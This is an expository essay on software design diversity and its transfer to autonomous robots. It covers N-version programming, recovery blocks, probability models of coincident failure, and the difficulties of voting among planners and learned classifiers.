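# Does software diversity carry over from conventional computing to autonomous robots?

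## The question and the ideas behind it

Software diversity, or design diversity, means building two or more versions of a component with different designs, so that they contain different faults. It is one technique of fault tolerance, the branch of computing that deals with keeping a system running when part of it is faulty. By the time *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) surveyed the field, engineers had built software that tolerates its own faults for railway switching, aircraft flight control and nuclear reactor monitoring. In *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* (2005), Benjamin Lussier and colleagues at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, proposed using software diversity in robots that decide for themselves what to do.

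Lussier and colleagues wanted to diversify a planning robot's domain model, a written description of the objects around the robot, the actions open to it and the constraints on those actions. A planner searches this description for a course of action that reaches the goal. If the description is wrong, the plan may well be wrong too, however well the search works. Under "model diversification", the robot would carry two or more models of the same domain, written differently, and could turn to another when one proved faulty. The researchers presented this as the counterpart of software diversification, in which the programs differ, but wrote that its efficiency for autonomous systems "remains to be seen".

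The LAAS group later tried the idea on a simulated rover, and other researchers have tried something similar with neural networks. Most of the criteria for judging this evidence come from older work on conventional programs.

### Why copies are not enough

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time before some input activates it.

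Simple duplication works well against physical faults because two processors seldom burn out at the same time, so a spare can take over. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of design faults, which are mistakes made while specifying or writing it. Avizienis points out that copying software also copies its dormant faults. All the copies then fail on the same demand, meaning a situation in which the system must respond correctly.

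The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501 in June 1996, for example, carried two inertial reference systems to supply guidance and attitude data, one active and one on stand-by. According to the extracts from the inquiry that Universität Bielefeld reproduces, the computer in the stand-by unit stopped working about 30 seconds after lift-off because a variable related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in its software. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which had identical hardware and software, failed for the same reason. The launcher lost all guidance information and destroyed itself.

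A differently designed second inertial reference system might have saved Ariane 501. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the loss to "specification and design errors" in the system's software. A second team might have avoided the design errors, but it could have reproduced the specification errors if it had worked from the same specification.

The idea behind software diversity is older than the electronic computer. Avizienis traces it to Dionysius Lardner, who in an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine recommended having the same computation done by "separate and independent computers", preferably by different methods. Babbage wrote in 1837 that if one arranged a complicated formula in two or more distinct ways and prepared a set of cards for each, one could be "quite secure" of the results if they agreed. He was too confident, because agreement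 is reassuring only to the extent that the methods do not go wrong in the same way.

Avizienis and his group at UCLA, who developed N-version programming from 1975 on, stated the idea more cautiously. They called it a "fundamental conjecture" that independent programming efforts would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more versions. Much of the method is meant to protect that independence. The programming teams may not talk to each other. They send their questions in writing to a coordinating team, which keeps the correspondence so that someone can later search it for a "fault leak", such as a casual conversation, a flaw in a shared manual or a faulty compiler that everyone used.

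Isolating the teams leaves differences between their versions to chance, but a project can also require them. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, distinguish random diversity, in which separate teams write their own versions, from enforced diversity, in which the project deliberately uses different algorithms or data structures. Avizienis adds programming languages, tools, test methods and the training of the programmers to the list. Researchers in his field have also experimented with writing separate specifications for the same user requirements. One experiment used three, written in a formal language, a semi-formal language and English. Separate specifications partly address the Ariane problem, though all versions still share the same user requirements.

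*Tolerance of Design Faults*, a later history by the LAAS group (Powell, Arlat and colleagues), cites a real system in which fault tolerance added between 42 and 71 per cent to the cost of the work from functional specification to system test.

### Three ways to use diverse versions

A system that runs several versions of a program needs an adjudicator to decide which output to use. The three classic schemes differ mainly in how the adjudicator works. *Software Fault Tolerant* (Alsarraj, 2025) gives the example of a sorting program that fails on negative numbers, and a variant of it can illustrate all three schemes. Suppose the input is 3, −1, 2. Version A drops minus signs and returns 1, 2, 3. Versions B and C, written by other programmers, return −1, 2, 3.

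The recovery block came out of a long study of system reliability that Brian Randell started at Newcastle in 1970. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, first published in 1975, Randell (1978) aimed to handle errors from "residual design inadequacies" and not merely occasional hardware malfunctions. The system saves its state, runs version A and applies an acceptance test, which checks a single output against stated properties. If the output passes, the system uses it and runs no other version. If it fails, the system restores the saved state, runs version B and tests again. This continues until a version passes or none is left. If none passes, the block has failed and the system should fall back to a safe state. Many implementations add a watchdog timer to catch a version that never finishes.

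Catching the error here depends mostly on the acceptance test. A test that checks only for ascending order would accept A's answer. A test that also compares sums would reject it, since the input adds up to 4 and A's output to 6, but would still accept the wrong answer 0, 1, 3. Shrivastava and Akinpelu, in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, point out that if designers intend a later version to give a degraded but acceptable service, the common test must be loose enough to accept that version's results. They propose adding a stronger check inside the primary version.

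In N-version programming, all the versions run on the same input, normally in parallel. At agreed points the adjudicator compares their outputs and takes the consensus, so B and C outvote A. The scheme is attractive because nobody has to specify in advance what a sorted list looks like. Avizienis contrasts the generic decision rule, which needs only a tolerance for small numerical or cosmetic differences, with the acceptance test, which somebody must devise for each application. The system can also use the vote to repair A: it can give A the state on which the others agree and let it rejoin.

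With only two versions, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which version is at fault, so the system has to shut down safely or recover some other way. With three, the danger is that two versions share an error and outvote the correct one. If C had also lost its minus signs, A and C would have outvoted B, and the repair would have copied their error into B.

N-self-checking software borrows from both schemes. At least two components run in parallel, and each checks its own output, using either one version and an acceptance test or two versions and a comparison. For example, A and B might form one pair, and C and a fourth version, D, another. If A and B disagree but C and D agree, the system drops the first pair and uses the second pair's result. It needs no majority and doesn't have to return to a saved state. It needs more versions, although Powell and colleagues note that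 the second member of a pair may do a simpler job, such as a less accurate calculation or the reverse function. Academics have studied this scheme less than the other two, but according to Powell and colleagues it is rather common in operational systems.

Some systems only need to stop before they do harm. For these, a safety bag may be enough. This is a separate, simpler component that blocks commands that violate stated safety rules. Lussier and colleagues describe one in the LAAS robots, the Request and Resource Checker, which sits between the decision-making layer and the modules that drive the hardware. It can stop the robot from doing something forbidden, but it cannot find another way to finish the mission.

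### What is different about a robot

The 2005 paper divides a decision component into two parts, either of which can contain faults: knowledge of the domain and an inference mechanism that draws conclusions from that knowledge. In a planner, the knowledge is the domain model and the heuristics (rules of thumb that guide the search), and the inference mechanism is the engine that runs the search.

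An inference mechanism is a program like any other, and its faults are mostly familiar ones, either a wrong algorithm or a coding mistake in a correct one. But the problems are often too hard to solve exactly in reasonable time, as Lussier and colleagues explain in the earlier paper, so designers may deliberately give up soundness (every conclusion is true under the system's assumptions) or completeness (the mechanism eventually reaches every true conclusion). When a planner designed this way finds no plan, there may be a bug, or a deliberate shortcut may have made the search miss a valid plan.

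Faults in knowledge are less familiar. Someone may write a wrong constraint, such as a driving time that is too short for rough ground, or leave a situation out of the domain model or out of a learned model's training data. The inference mechanism can then work perfectly and still produce a bad plan because, as Powell and colleagues observe, the domain model effectively defines which plans the planner can produce. Omissions look harder for diversity to handle than slips, because two people are more likely to overlook the same kind of obstacle than to make the same slip.

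Robots also meet trouble that is nobody's mistake, and the LAAS group calls the ability to handle it robustness. The term is vague, and Lussier and colleagues mention that the Santa Fe Institute had collected seventeen definitions of it. They narrow it to delivering correct service in adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment and that the specification covers only implicitly, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change of light that affects the sensors. Fault tolerance is delivering correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software fault. The 2005 paper keeps this distinction.

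Robots already have a good deal of redundancy for the sake of robustness. A robot may combine camera, laser and bumper to detect obstacles, and when a plan fails it can make a new one from wherever it is. Replanning deals well with a blocked corridor but much less well with a faulty domain model, because the new plan comes from the same model and may contain the same mistake. A second model could help there, but a robot cannot easily distinguish the two cases. Powell and colleagues point out that a correct plan can fail because of the environment, so a failed plan does not prove that the model was wrong. A failure can also have both causes, when the environment presents a situation that the designer left out of the model.

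Both definitions rest on correct service, meaning service that meets a specification fixed beforehand. Such a specification can be written for a sorting program, but nobody can write down the right response to everything a robot may meet in an open environment. The 2005 paper therefore adds acceptable service, which people judge good enough afterwards, given what the system met. For example, a rover may set out to photograph five rocks and return with four pictures. Its operators may be content if boulders blocked the way to the fifth rock, but they should not be if a usable route existed and was missing from the rover's model. An adjudicator, however, has to choose between plans while the rover is still on its way, before anyone knows which case will apply. Nor can it just compare the plans, because several quite dissimilar ones may all be valid, which is why Powell and colleagues ruled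 out N-version voting for planners.

In their 2005 paper, Lussier and colleagues advised against learning in critical systems. Their earlier paper suggests one reason for caution, since soundness and completeness usually hold for state-space search and constraint planning but not for neural networks. The advice is now mainly of historical interest because robots have come to rely on learned models, especially for perception. What a model learns from its training data is stored in numerical weights, and nobody can find a missing situation by reading the weights, as they can by reading a domain model. The question about diversity therefore now covers both models that people write in different ways and models that they train in different ways, and there is no reason to assume that the answer is the same for both.

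### Three conditions for the transfer

Powell and colleagues report that all the published modelling and experimental studies they know of tie the effectiveness of these schemes to the independence of the versions, the quality of the vote or acceptance test, and the quality of error detection and recovery. They add that some writers present this finding optimistically and others pessimistically, but all agree on the finding itself. These three factors can serve as conditions for judging diversity in robots, although the LAAS group did not state them in this form.

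Software diversity helps only if the versions seldom fail together. When two or more fail on the same demand, engineers call it a coincident failure, and a spare version does not help. The benefit therefore depends on how far the versions' failures overlap, not only on how different the versions look or how reliable each one is. In a robot, failures could overlap because all the modellers forgot the same situation, two sets of training data have the same gaps, or a single sensor feeds every version.

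A bad output must also be recognisable. The sorting program needed a good enough test for this, whereas a robot's plan or command has to be judged when many answers are acceptable and no correct answer is available for comparison.

Finally, recovery must still be possible once the robot or its supervisor has recognised the error. The recovery block depends on the system being able to return to its saved state. Johnson, in *Software Design Techniques*, warns that the scheme becomes complicated when the failed module has had side effects, for example on equipment under its control. Robot software is meant to have such effects. By the time an error appears, the robot has moved, used some of its battery and may have missed its chance to transmit, and restoring a checkpoint in memory undoes none of this. The robot has to continue from its current situation, and sometimes it can no longer reach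 its goal.

Suppose that one version runs first and a second stands by. The system then recovers from a fraction *d* × *r* × *s* of the first version's failures, where *d* is the share of failures that the adjudicator detects, *r* is the share of detected failures from which recovery is still possible, and *s* is the share of those recoverable cases that the second version handles properly. If each is 0.9 (figures for illustration only), the system recovers from about 73 per cent of failures. If *r* drops to 0.3, because most errors come to light only after the robot has acted, the figure is 24 per cent, and a second version that never failed would raise it only to 27 per cent. The formula also leaves out false alarms, each of which replaces a sound output with one that may be worse.

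## Probability theory of versions that fail together

A program with a design fault fails every time it meets a demand that triggers the fault. We can still speak of its probability of failure because nobody knows which demand a robot will meet next. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a program by the set of demands on which it fails. Its probability of failure is the chance that the next demand falls in that set. This chance depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of demand occurs in use. A single demand can be a whole sequence of sensor readings, such as those recorded over two seconds as a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

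The chance that two versions fail together depends on how much their sets of failure-causing demands overlap. Engineers who duplicate hardware often multiply the parts' failure probabilities, so two parts that each fail once in a thousand demands are expected to fail together once in a million. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In the 1980s, theorists worked out why software failures usually are not independent, even when the programming teams never speak to each other.

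### Independent development, dependent failure

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on demand x. Demands that many programmers would handle incorrectly have a high θ, and Littlewood and colleagues call θ the difficulty of the demand.

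Suppose that two teams each produce a version without any contact. For a fixed demand x, the failure of one version carries no information about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But the next demand is not fixed. Averaging over the operational profile gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The second step uses the definition of variance. E[θ] is the probability that a single version fails, and its square is the probability that two versions both fail if their failures are independent. The variance, which is never negative, is added to this. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if θ is the same on all demands that can occur in use, a condition they thought unlikely to hold in most applications.

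In an invented example, a robot has to detect obstacles. In 95 per cent of situations this is easy, and a version fails with probability 0.001. The other 5 per cent are hard, and a version fails with probability 0.2. One version then fails on 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01095 of demands. Two versions fail together on 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.2², or about 0.0020, so adding the second version makes failures about 5.5 times rarer. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together on only 0.00012 of demands, about 91 times less often than one version alone.

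The gap arises because a failure of the first version is evidence that the situation is hard. Hard situations account for 0.01 of the first version's failure probability of 0.01095, so once it has failed, there is a 91 per cent chance that the situation is hard. The second version therefore fails with probability 0.18 rather than 0.011. In the recovery formula at the end of the previous section, *s*, the share of cases that the second version handles properly, would be about 0.82 instead of 0.99.

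The versions' failures are correlated because difficulty varies from one demand to another. If θ were 0.2 on every demand, the versions would be unreliable but would fail independently.

The calculation so far assumes an adjudicator that always picks the correct output when there is one. A majority vote among three versions needs at least two to be correct, so it fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ on a demand of difficulty θ. In the example, the vote fails with probability 0.0052, only about half as often as a single version.

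Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of using larger numbers of versions. In one hypothetical population, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A single version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. Voting among five versions reduces this by a factor of about a hundred, but the factor would be more than a hundred thousand if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough with independent failures.

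Adding versions can even make a system less reliable. When more than half of the population of programs fails on a demand, a larger majority vote is more likely to return the wrong answer. At θ = 0.6, for example, a single version fails with probability 0.6 and a vote of three fails with probability 0.648. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure probability approaches the share of demands on which most programs fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions gave the lowest failure probability. They thought the most extreme of these cases highly unlikely for conventional software, but it is more plausible for neural networks that were never trained on a certain kind of obstacle.

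Some variation in θ comes from "error masking" rather than from what programmers find hard. Bishop (1995) describes this effect in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Suppose a robot brakes if any one of several conditions is true, and each version sometimes gets one of the conditions wrong. The error reaches the output only when all the other conditions are false. If that happens a fraction P₀ of the time, and the internal errors occur independently with probabilities e₁ and e₂, then the versions fail with probabilities P₀e₁ and P₀e₂ but fail together with probability P₀e₁e₂. This is 1/P₀ times the product of their failure probabilities. With P₀ = 0.1, the versions fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. According to Bishop, masking occurs to some extent in all programs, because it can happen wherever a calculation turns many values into fewer.

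The teams in the derivation also share a specification, so θ already accounts for the mistakes that specification leads programmers to make. The analysis must also account for shared training data. Suppose the 0.2 in the example arises because one data collection in five misses the hard situations, and every network trained on such a collection fails in them. Two teams that collect their own data both fail in a hard situation with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, as before, but if they use the same collection, that probability is 0.2. The pair then fails on about 0.01 of demands, hardly less often than one network alone. This case is extreme, but it shows why different network architectures may help little if the data are the same.

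### Making the versions differ

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes random diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend it to enforced diversity. Each development method has its own population of programs and therefore its own difficulty function, θA or θB. On a fixed demand the two versions both fail with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging over the profile gives

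P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

If the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance and the result is Eckhardt and Lee's. If they differ, the covariance can be negative, which happens when demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two versions then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose that in the example one version works from a camera and the other from radar. Low sun and similar conditions make 2.5 per cent of situations hard for the camera version, and a different 2.5 per cent, perhaps among metal fences, are hard for the radar version. Each version fails with probability 0.2 in its own hard situations and 0.001 everywhere else, so its overall failure probability is 0.0060. The two versions fail together with probability 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.001, or about 0.000011, compared with 0.000036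 if their failures were independent. Two camera versions would fail together about ninety times as often as the camera and radar pair.

This depends on the two sets of hard situations being separate. Suppose 0.5 per cent of situations, perhaps those with heavy snow, change from easy to hard for both versions. The probability of joint failure rises about 19-fold, to 0.00021, and these situations account for 95 per cent of it. Yet each version's failure probability rises only from 0.0060 to 0.0070, so someone who tested the versions separately could easily miss the change.

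Different sensors, unlike different programming languages, give a physical reason to expect different hard situations. But Littlewood and colleagues warn against inferring too much from this, because engineers use different sensors mainly to keep physical failures from coinciding, which is little evidence about design faults in the software that interprets the readings. In 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found a negative correlation in one set of experimental programs, but they needed dozens of versions from the two methods to do so, and no ordinary project will have that many.

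Mixing methods can be worthwhile even when the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, E[θAθB] is never larger than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of the two unmixed pairs. If the unmixed pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either.

If the methods are not equally good, combining them may make joint failure more likely. In the example, before the snow, two camera versions fail together on 0.0010 of demands. Suppose the radar version failed a quarter of the time in situations that are hard for the camera. Those situations alone would give a camera and radar pair a joint failure probability of 0.025 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.00125, so a second camera version would be the better choice, even though radar is more diverse. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that two methods that are each inferior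 on average may make the best pair if they fail in sufficiently different places.

The advice to mix methods applies to systems in which one correct version is enough. Littlewood and colleagues report that it can fail for majority voting. One can construct three equally reliable methods whose versions, voting together, do worse than three versions from one method, or even than three copies of one program. This counts against voting as the default way to use diversity in a robot, as does the separate problem that valid plans may differ.

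### From the average to a particular pair

All these results are averages over programs that teams might have written, so they may not describe the two particular versions a robot carries. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the theory with an artificial case that has five demands and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, and a random pair fails with probability 0.0037. But two of the four programs fail on exactly the same demands, so pairing them gains nothing. Another program fails only on a demand that the other three all handle, so pairing it with any of them gives a system that never fails.

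For two known versions the joint failure probability has the same form as before, the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance. The covariance is now between two functions, one for each version, that equal 1 on demands where the version fails and 0 where it succeeds. Nobody knows these functions in full, so the developers have to test the pair. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without a failure before one can be 99 per cent confident that it fails on no more than one in a thousand. By the same calculation, showing that the camera and radar pair has a failure probability of no more than 0.000011 would take about 420,000 failure-free demands, all representative of actual use.

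Even so, if one correct output is enough and the adjudicator is perfect, a pair of versions is always at least as reliable as the better of the two. Diversity may also reduce the risk of a very unreliable system by more than it reduces the average failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a case in which a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but lowers the upper bound that developers can claim with 99 per cent confidence from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if good versions all share a few faults while the additional faults of bad versions are scattered, because a second version would then do little for a good first version but would protect against an unusually bad one.

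### What an open environment does to the formulas

Eckhardt and Lee assume that successive inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a robot, both parts of this assumption are doubtful. Fog that makes two versions fail on one camera frame will probably make them fail on the next, so trying again a moment later may not help. The distribution also changes with the season, the town and the job.

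Suppose the robot with the camera and radar pair moves, with its software unchanged, to a snowier town where the share of shared hard situations is 2 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. Each version then fails about 43 per cent more often, but the pair fails together nearly four times as often. A joint failure rate measured in one place may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when the single-version rates look similar.

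Shifts of this kind involve situations that the developers know about. A situation missing from every training set, or from every domain model, is worse. For the pair whose hard situations are separate, suppose that 0.1 per cent of situations are of a kind that nobody thought of, and that each version fails in them nine times out of ten. Each version's failure probability rises by 15 per cent, but the probability of joint failure rises about 75-fold, to 0.0008. Adding more voting versions would not help, because θ is above one half in these situations. Test data from the same source as the training data would not reveal the problem, because they would lack the same situations.

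Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, modelled a self-driving car in which perception and the driving policy can both fail on the same hazard. The driving policy decides how the car responds and, in this model, includes the safety monitors. The model quantifies coincident failure in a vehicle, although the two components are not diverse versions, since they do different jobs one after the other and either can cause an accident alone.

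The researchers divided driving into eight states by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They estimated how often a car moves between these states from recordings of human drivers. In a braking state, perception may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or miss it, and the driving policy may then respond wrongly. They ran the model for up to 9,100 hours of driving, about a year of continuous driving.

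When only perception could fail, and it missed one hazard in a thousand, the probability of a serious accident over that time was about 0.001. When only the driving policy could fail, the probability was 0.012 at the higher of the two failure rates the researchers tried. In other runs, the policy could fail only after a late detection, so an accident required both components to fail on the same hazard. When perception missed one hazard in ten thousand in those runs, the probability of a serious accident was of the order of 0.0001.

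Popov and colleagues regard the rarity of such double failures as an example of the value of defence in depth, but that rarity depends a good deal on the figures they chose. They describe their values for perception as optimistic compared with real systems. They also use a single type of hazard, with one probability of overlooking it in each driving state. Within a state, then, no hazard is harder to see than another, so the model omits the variation that Eckhardt and Lee found to be decisive. The model does allow the policy to do worse after a late detection, up to a thousand times worse in some runs, but this hardly affected the results because perception failed so rarely. Popov and colleagues note that an especially hazardous environment may also be especially challenging for perception. They treat the rates as constant over time, and because data on several of the accident rates are lacking,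 they tried a range of values.

### Reliability models for learned versions

The formulas for learned models look different but rest on the same idea. In *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, Machida considers two image classifiers that recognise traffic lights on a vehicle. He defines α as the fraction of the better classifier's errors that occur on images the other classifier also gets wrong. If the better classifier fails with probability f, both fail on the same image with probability αf. In the first obstacle example, α would average about 0.18.

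Machida adds a second kind of diversity, in the input. A classifier that misreads an image from one camera may correctly read an image of the same scene from another camera. He writes β for the probability that it misreads the second image as well. One model with two cameras then fails with probability βf.

If f = 0.2 for both models, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, two models with one camera fail together with probability 0.10, and one model with two cameras fails on both images with probability 0.08. With two models and two cameras, when the first model fails on its image, there is a 0.4 chance that it would also fail on the second image. The second model fails on half of such images, and on 0.125 of the images on which the first model would succeed. Given that the first model has failed, the second therefore fails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.275, so both fail with probability 0.2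 × 0.275 = 0.055.

Adding diversity can make the pair less reliable in this model. If the two classifiers never misread the same image (α = 0), the pair never fails with one camera, but with two cameras it fails with probability 0.03, because each classifier may receive a different image that it misreads. A designer would have to measure both kinds of overlap before adding a camera.

Machida assumes that the system fails only when both models fail, so he too assumes a perfect adjudicator. He also fixes the set of possible inputs, weights them equally, and treats α and β as constants. If snow becomes more common, α will change even though the models have not. A robot cannot update α from driving alone, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

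In a more recent paper from the same group, *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) refer to earlier numerical analyses of three-version systems by Wen and Machida and add a measure of risk. They multiply the probability of each misreading of a sign by its severity. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70, for example, is far worse than mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing. They use the result to decide how much weight to give each model's vote.

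This is a sensible addition, since two versions that fail together can do so harmlessly or disastrously. The weights depend on error probabilities estimated from collections of traffic-sign images, and those probabilities may not hold on a given road. Risk analyses of this type usually consider how often failures happen, how serious they are, and how likely they are to be detected before they do harm. Gao and colleagues leave out detection because their system works in real time.

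### A second channel that may be perfect

All the models so far require someone to estimate how far two sets of failures overlap. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) avoid this estimate for one kind of system. Channel A is conventional software, which presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have no faults. They call Channel B "possibly perfect".

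For channel A one needs the probability that it fails on a random demand. For channel B one needs the probability that it is not perfect, which is a different kind of quantity. Either B contains a fault or it does not, whatever the robot meets next. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot make B more likely to have a fault. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

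The result is an upper bound because it allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues make clear in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the product is valid only when B is simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect.

Let A be the obstacle detector from the first example, which fails on 0.01095 of demands, and suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that B is imperfect. The bound is then 0.00011, about eighteen times lower than the 0.0020 for two complex versions, and calculating it does not require knowing which situations are hard for B. The bound still depends on the operational profile, because A's failure probability does. The 1 per cent is also a judgement, not a measurable frequency, and an assessor who has misunderstood the hazard may be too optimistic about both channels.

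*Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning*, a summary of the argument, lists at least one guaranteed safe state among the conditions the architecture must meet. A slow rover can usually reach one by stopping, and the safety bag in the LAAS robots is a natural candidate for channel B. A drone in flight or a car in the fast lane cannot reach a safe state so easily. The bound also leaves out unnecessary stops, which may be harmless in a reactor but can ruin a robot's mission.

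Sensors are a further difficulty, because the theorem counts a channel as perfect only if the whole channel, including its sensors, never fails on any demand. Suppose B halts the robot whenever a laser scanner reports an object within a metre. Engineers may well be able to prove that the program does this, but the laser may pass straight through a glass door, and then B fails although its program has no fault. Hardly anyone would claim perfection for a channel that depends on a laser in an open environment.

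One can still apply the bound to B's program, but must add the probability of an ordinary coincident failure in which A fails while the laser misleads B. If the laser misleads B in 0.1 per cent of situations and these are unrelated to A's difficulties, the added term is about 0.00001 and hardly matters. If all these situations are among those that are hard for A, the term is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, which is more than the original bound. If A uses the same laser and fails whenever B does, the term is 0.001, about nine times the bound, however simple B's program is.

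## How to judge outputs when many answers are acceptable

Most of the calculations so far assume a perfect adjudicator, which picks the correct output whenever at least one version produces it. A real voter can only measure how close the versions' outputs are to each other, not to the correct output, and treat agreement as a sign of correctness. This works only if correct versions agree, and even fault-free conventional programs sometimes disagree.

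### What a vote presupposes

If the outputs are whole numbers or yes-or-no decisions, the voter can require an exact match. Calculations with fractions need a tolerance. Computers round fractions to a limited number of digits, so two correct programs may get slightly different results if they do the same sums in a different order. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter from a textbook on software fault tolerance, calls outputs within the tolerance "similar results", whether they are right or wrong. Two wrong outputs may pass as similar and win the vote if the tolerance is too wide, but a tolerance that is too narrow makes correct outputs count as different, and the vote fails.

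Even a sensible tolerance can give an ambiguous result. Suppose three versions put an obstacle at 4.95, 5.03 and 5.11 metres, and the tolerance is 0.10. The middle reading agrees with both others, but they disagree with each other, so there are two overlapping majorities. Taking the middle value solves this case, but Powell and colleagues list precision problems in the voter, along with correlated faults, as the primary causes of failure in N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about programs generated by language models, still mentions the "fuzziness of floating-point arithmetic" as a practical difficulty.

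When a problem has more than one correct answer, no tolerance setting helps. The textbook chapter gives root-finding as an example. The roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 3. Two correct programs may return different roots, and so may one program that starts its search from different points. A voter with a narrow tolerance would report a failure. A voter with a tolerance of 1 that averaged the answers would return 2.5, which is not a root.

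### The consistent comparison problem

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software*, described a less obvious difficulty that arises when a program compares a calculated number with a threshold and does different things on either side of it. Suppose a specification requires a robot to slow from 6 to 2 metres per second when the nearest obstacle is less than 20 metres away. One version calculates a distance of 19.99 metres and slows to 2 metres per second, while another calculates 20.01 metres and stays at 6. Both versions follow the specification, and their distances differ by only two centimetres, but no reasonable tolerance would treat the two speeds as the same.

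With three versions and one threshold, at least two versions end up on the same side, and either output is acceptable so close to the threshold, so the vote still works. A second threshold can defeat it. Suppose a version that has slowed down must also stop if the obstacle is moving faster than 1 metre per second. Versions A and B both slow down, but A calculates an obstacle speed of 1.01 and stops, while B calculates 0.99 and continues at 2. Version C never slowed down and continues at 6. The outputs 0, 2 and 6 have no majority, although none of the versions has a fault. Any version would have driven the robot acceptably on its own, so the fault tolerance itself causes the failure.

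Adding a tolerance or rounding only moves the point at which the versions disagree. If they treat anything up to 20.1 metres as "less than 20", they will disagree when one calculates 20.09 and the other 20.11. If they round to the nearest metre, they will disagree at 19.49 and 19.51. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no rule that each version applies on its own can solve this. A rule that gave the same result for any two distances less than five centimetres apart would have to treat 19.99 like 20.01, 20.01 like 20.03, and so on along the whole scale. It would therefore give the same result for every distance, which would make it useless.

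The versions could instead exchange their distances and agree on one before comparing it with the threshold. The textbook chapter lists such cross-check points among the impractical remedies. Cross-check points would also require every version to calculate the same intermediate quantities, which leaves less room for different designs.

There is no general way to estimate how often the problem will occur, but on a robot it is not necessarily rare. A robot that moves at 6 metres per second and takes ten readings a second travels 60 centimetres between readings. If two versions' distance estimates differ by 2 centimetres, they will fall on opposite sides of the threshold in about one approach in thirty.

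In that case the disagreement lasts for a single reading. Brilliant and colleagues suggest that each version signal when a comparison was too close to trust, so that the voter can temporarily ignore its output. If several versions signal at once, the system briefly has little or no fault tolerance.

Disagreement between versions can last longer when they store the result of a comparison. If an aircraft's flight mode depends on its height, versions that choose different modes near the boundary will soon agree again, provided they keep checking the height. But if one version marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, it may never again agree with versions that kept using the sensor. Switching to a backup or a safe state seems to be the only practical remedy for such systems. The maps built by different versions of a robot's software could diverge in the same way. One version might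 measure a doorway at 0.79 metres, mark it as too narrow and never plan a route through it again, while another measures it at 0.81 metres and keeps using it.

### Three planners and one obstacle

Correct conventional programs disagree only near a threshold, but correct planners may disagree most of the time. Powell and colleagues therefore ruled out voting on plans.

Suppose a robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a crate in the middle of a wide corridor. Planner A passes the crate at the same speed on a path 1.2 metres to the left, planner B does the same on the right, and planner C brakes. All three plans are safe, but no two match, so there is no majority. Averaging A's and B's paths would send the robot straight into the crate.

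Voting on steering and speed separately is no better. The steering offsets are 1.2 metres left, 1.2 metres right and, for the braking planner, zero, so the middle value is zero. Two of the three planners output a speed of 2 metres per second, so that speed wins the vote. The robot would therefore drive straight ahead at full speed, which none of the planners proposed.

If C had also gone left, A and C would have outvoted B. The robot would have been safe, but the adjudicator would have recorded B as faulty. Some voting systems then cut off the dissenting version, as the railway interlocking at Rome's Termini station does. A robot that treated its planners this way would gradually lose sound planners that chose less common routes. If votes are frequent, the majority may also alternate between left and right. Each plan is safe if the robot follows it to the end, but a robot that keeps switching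 between them can still hit the crate.

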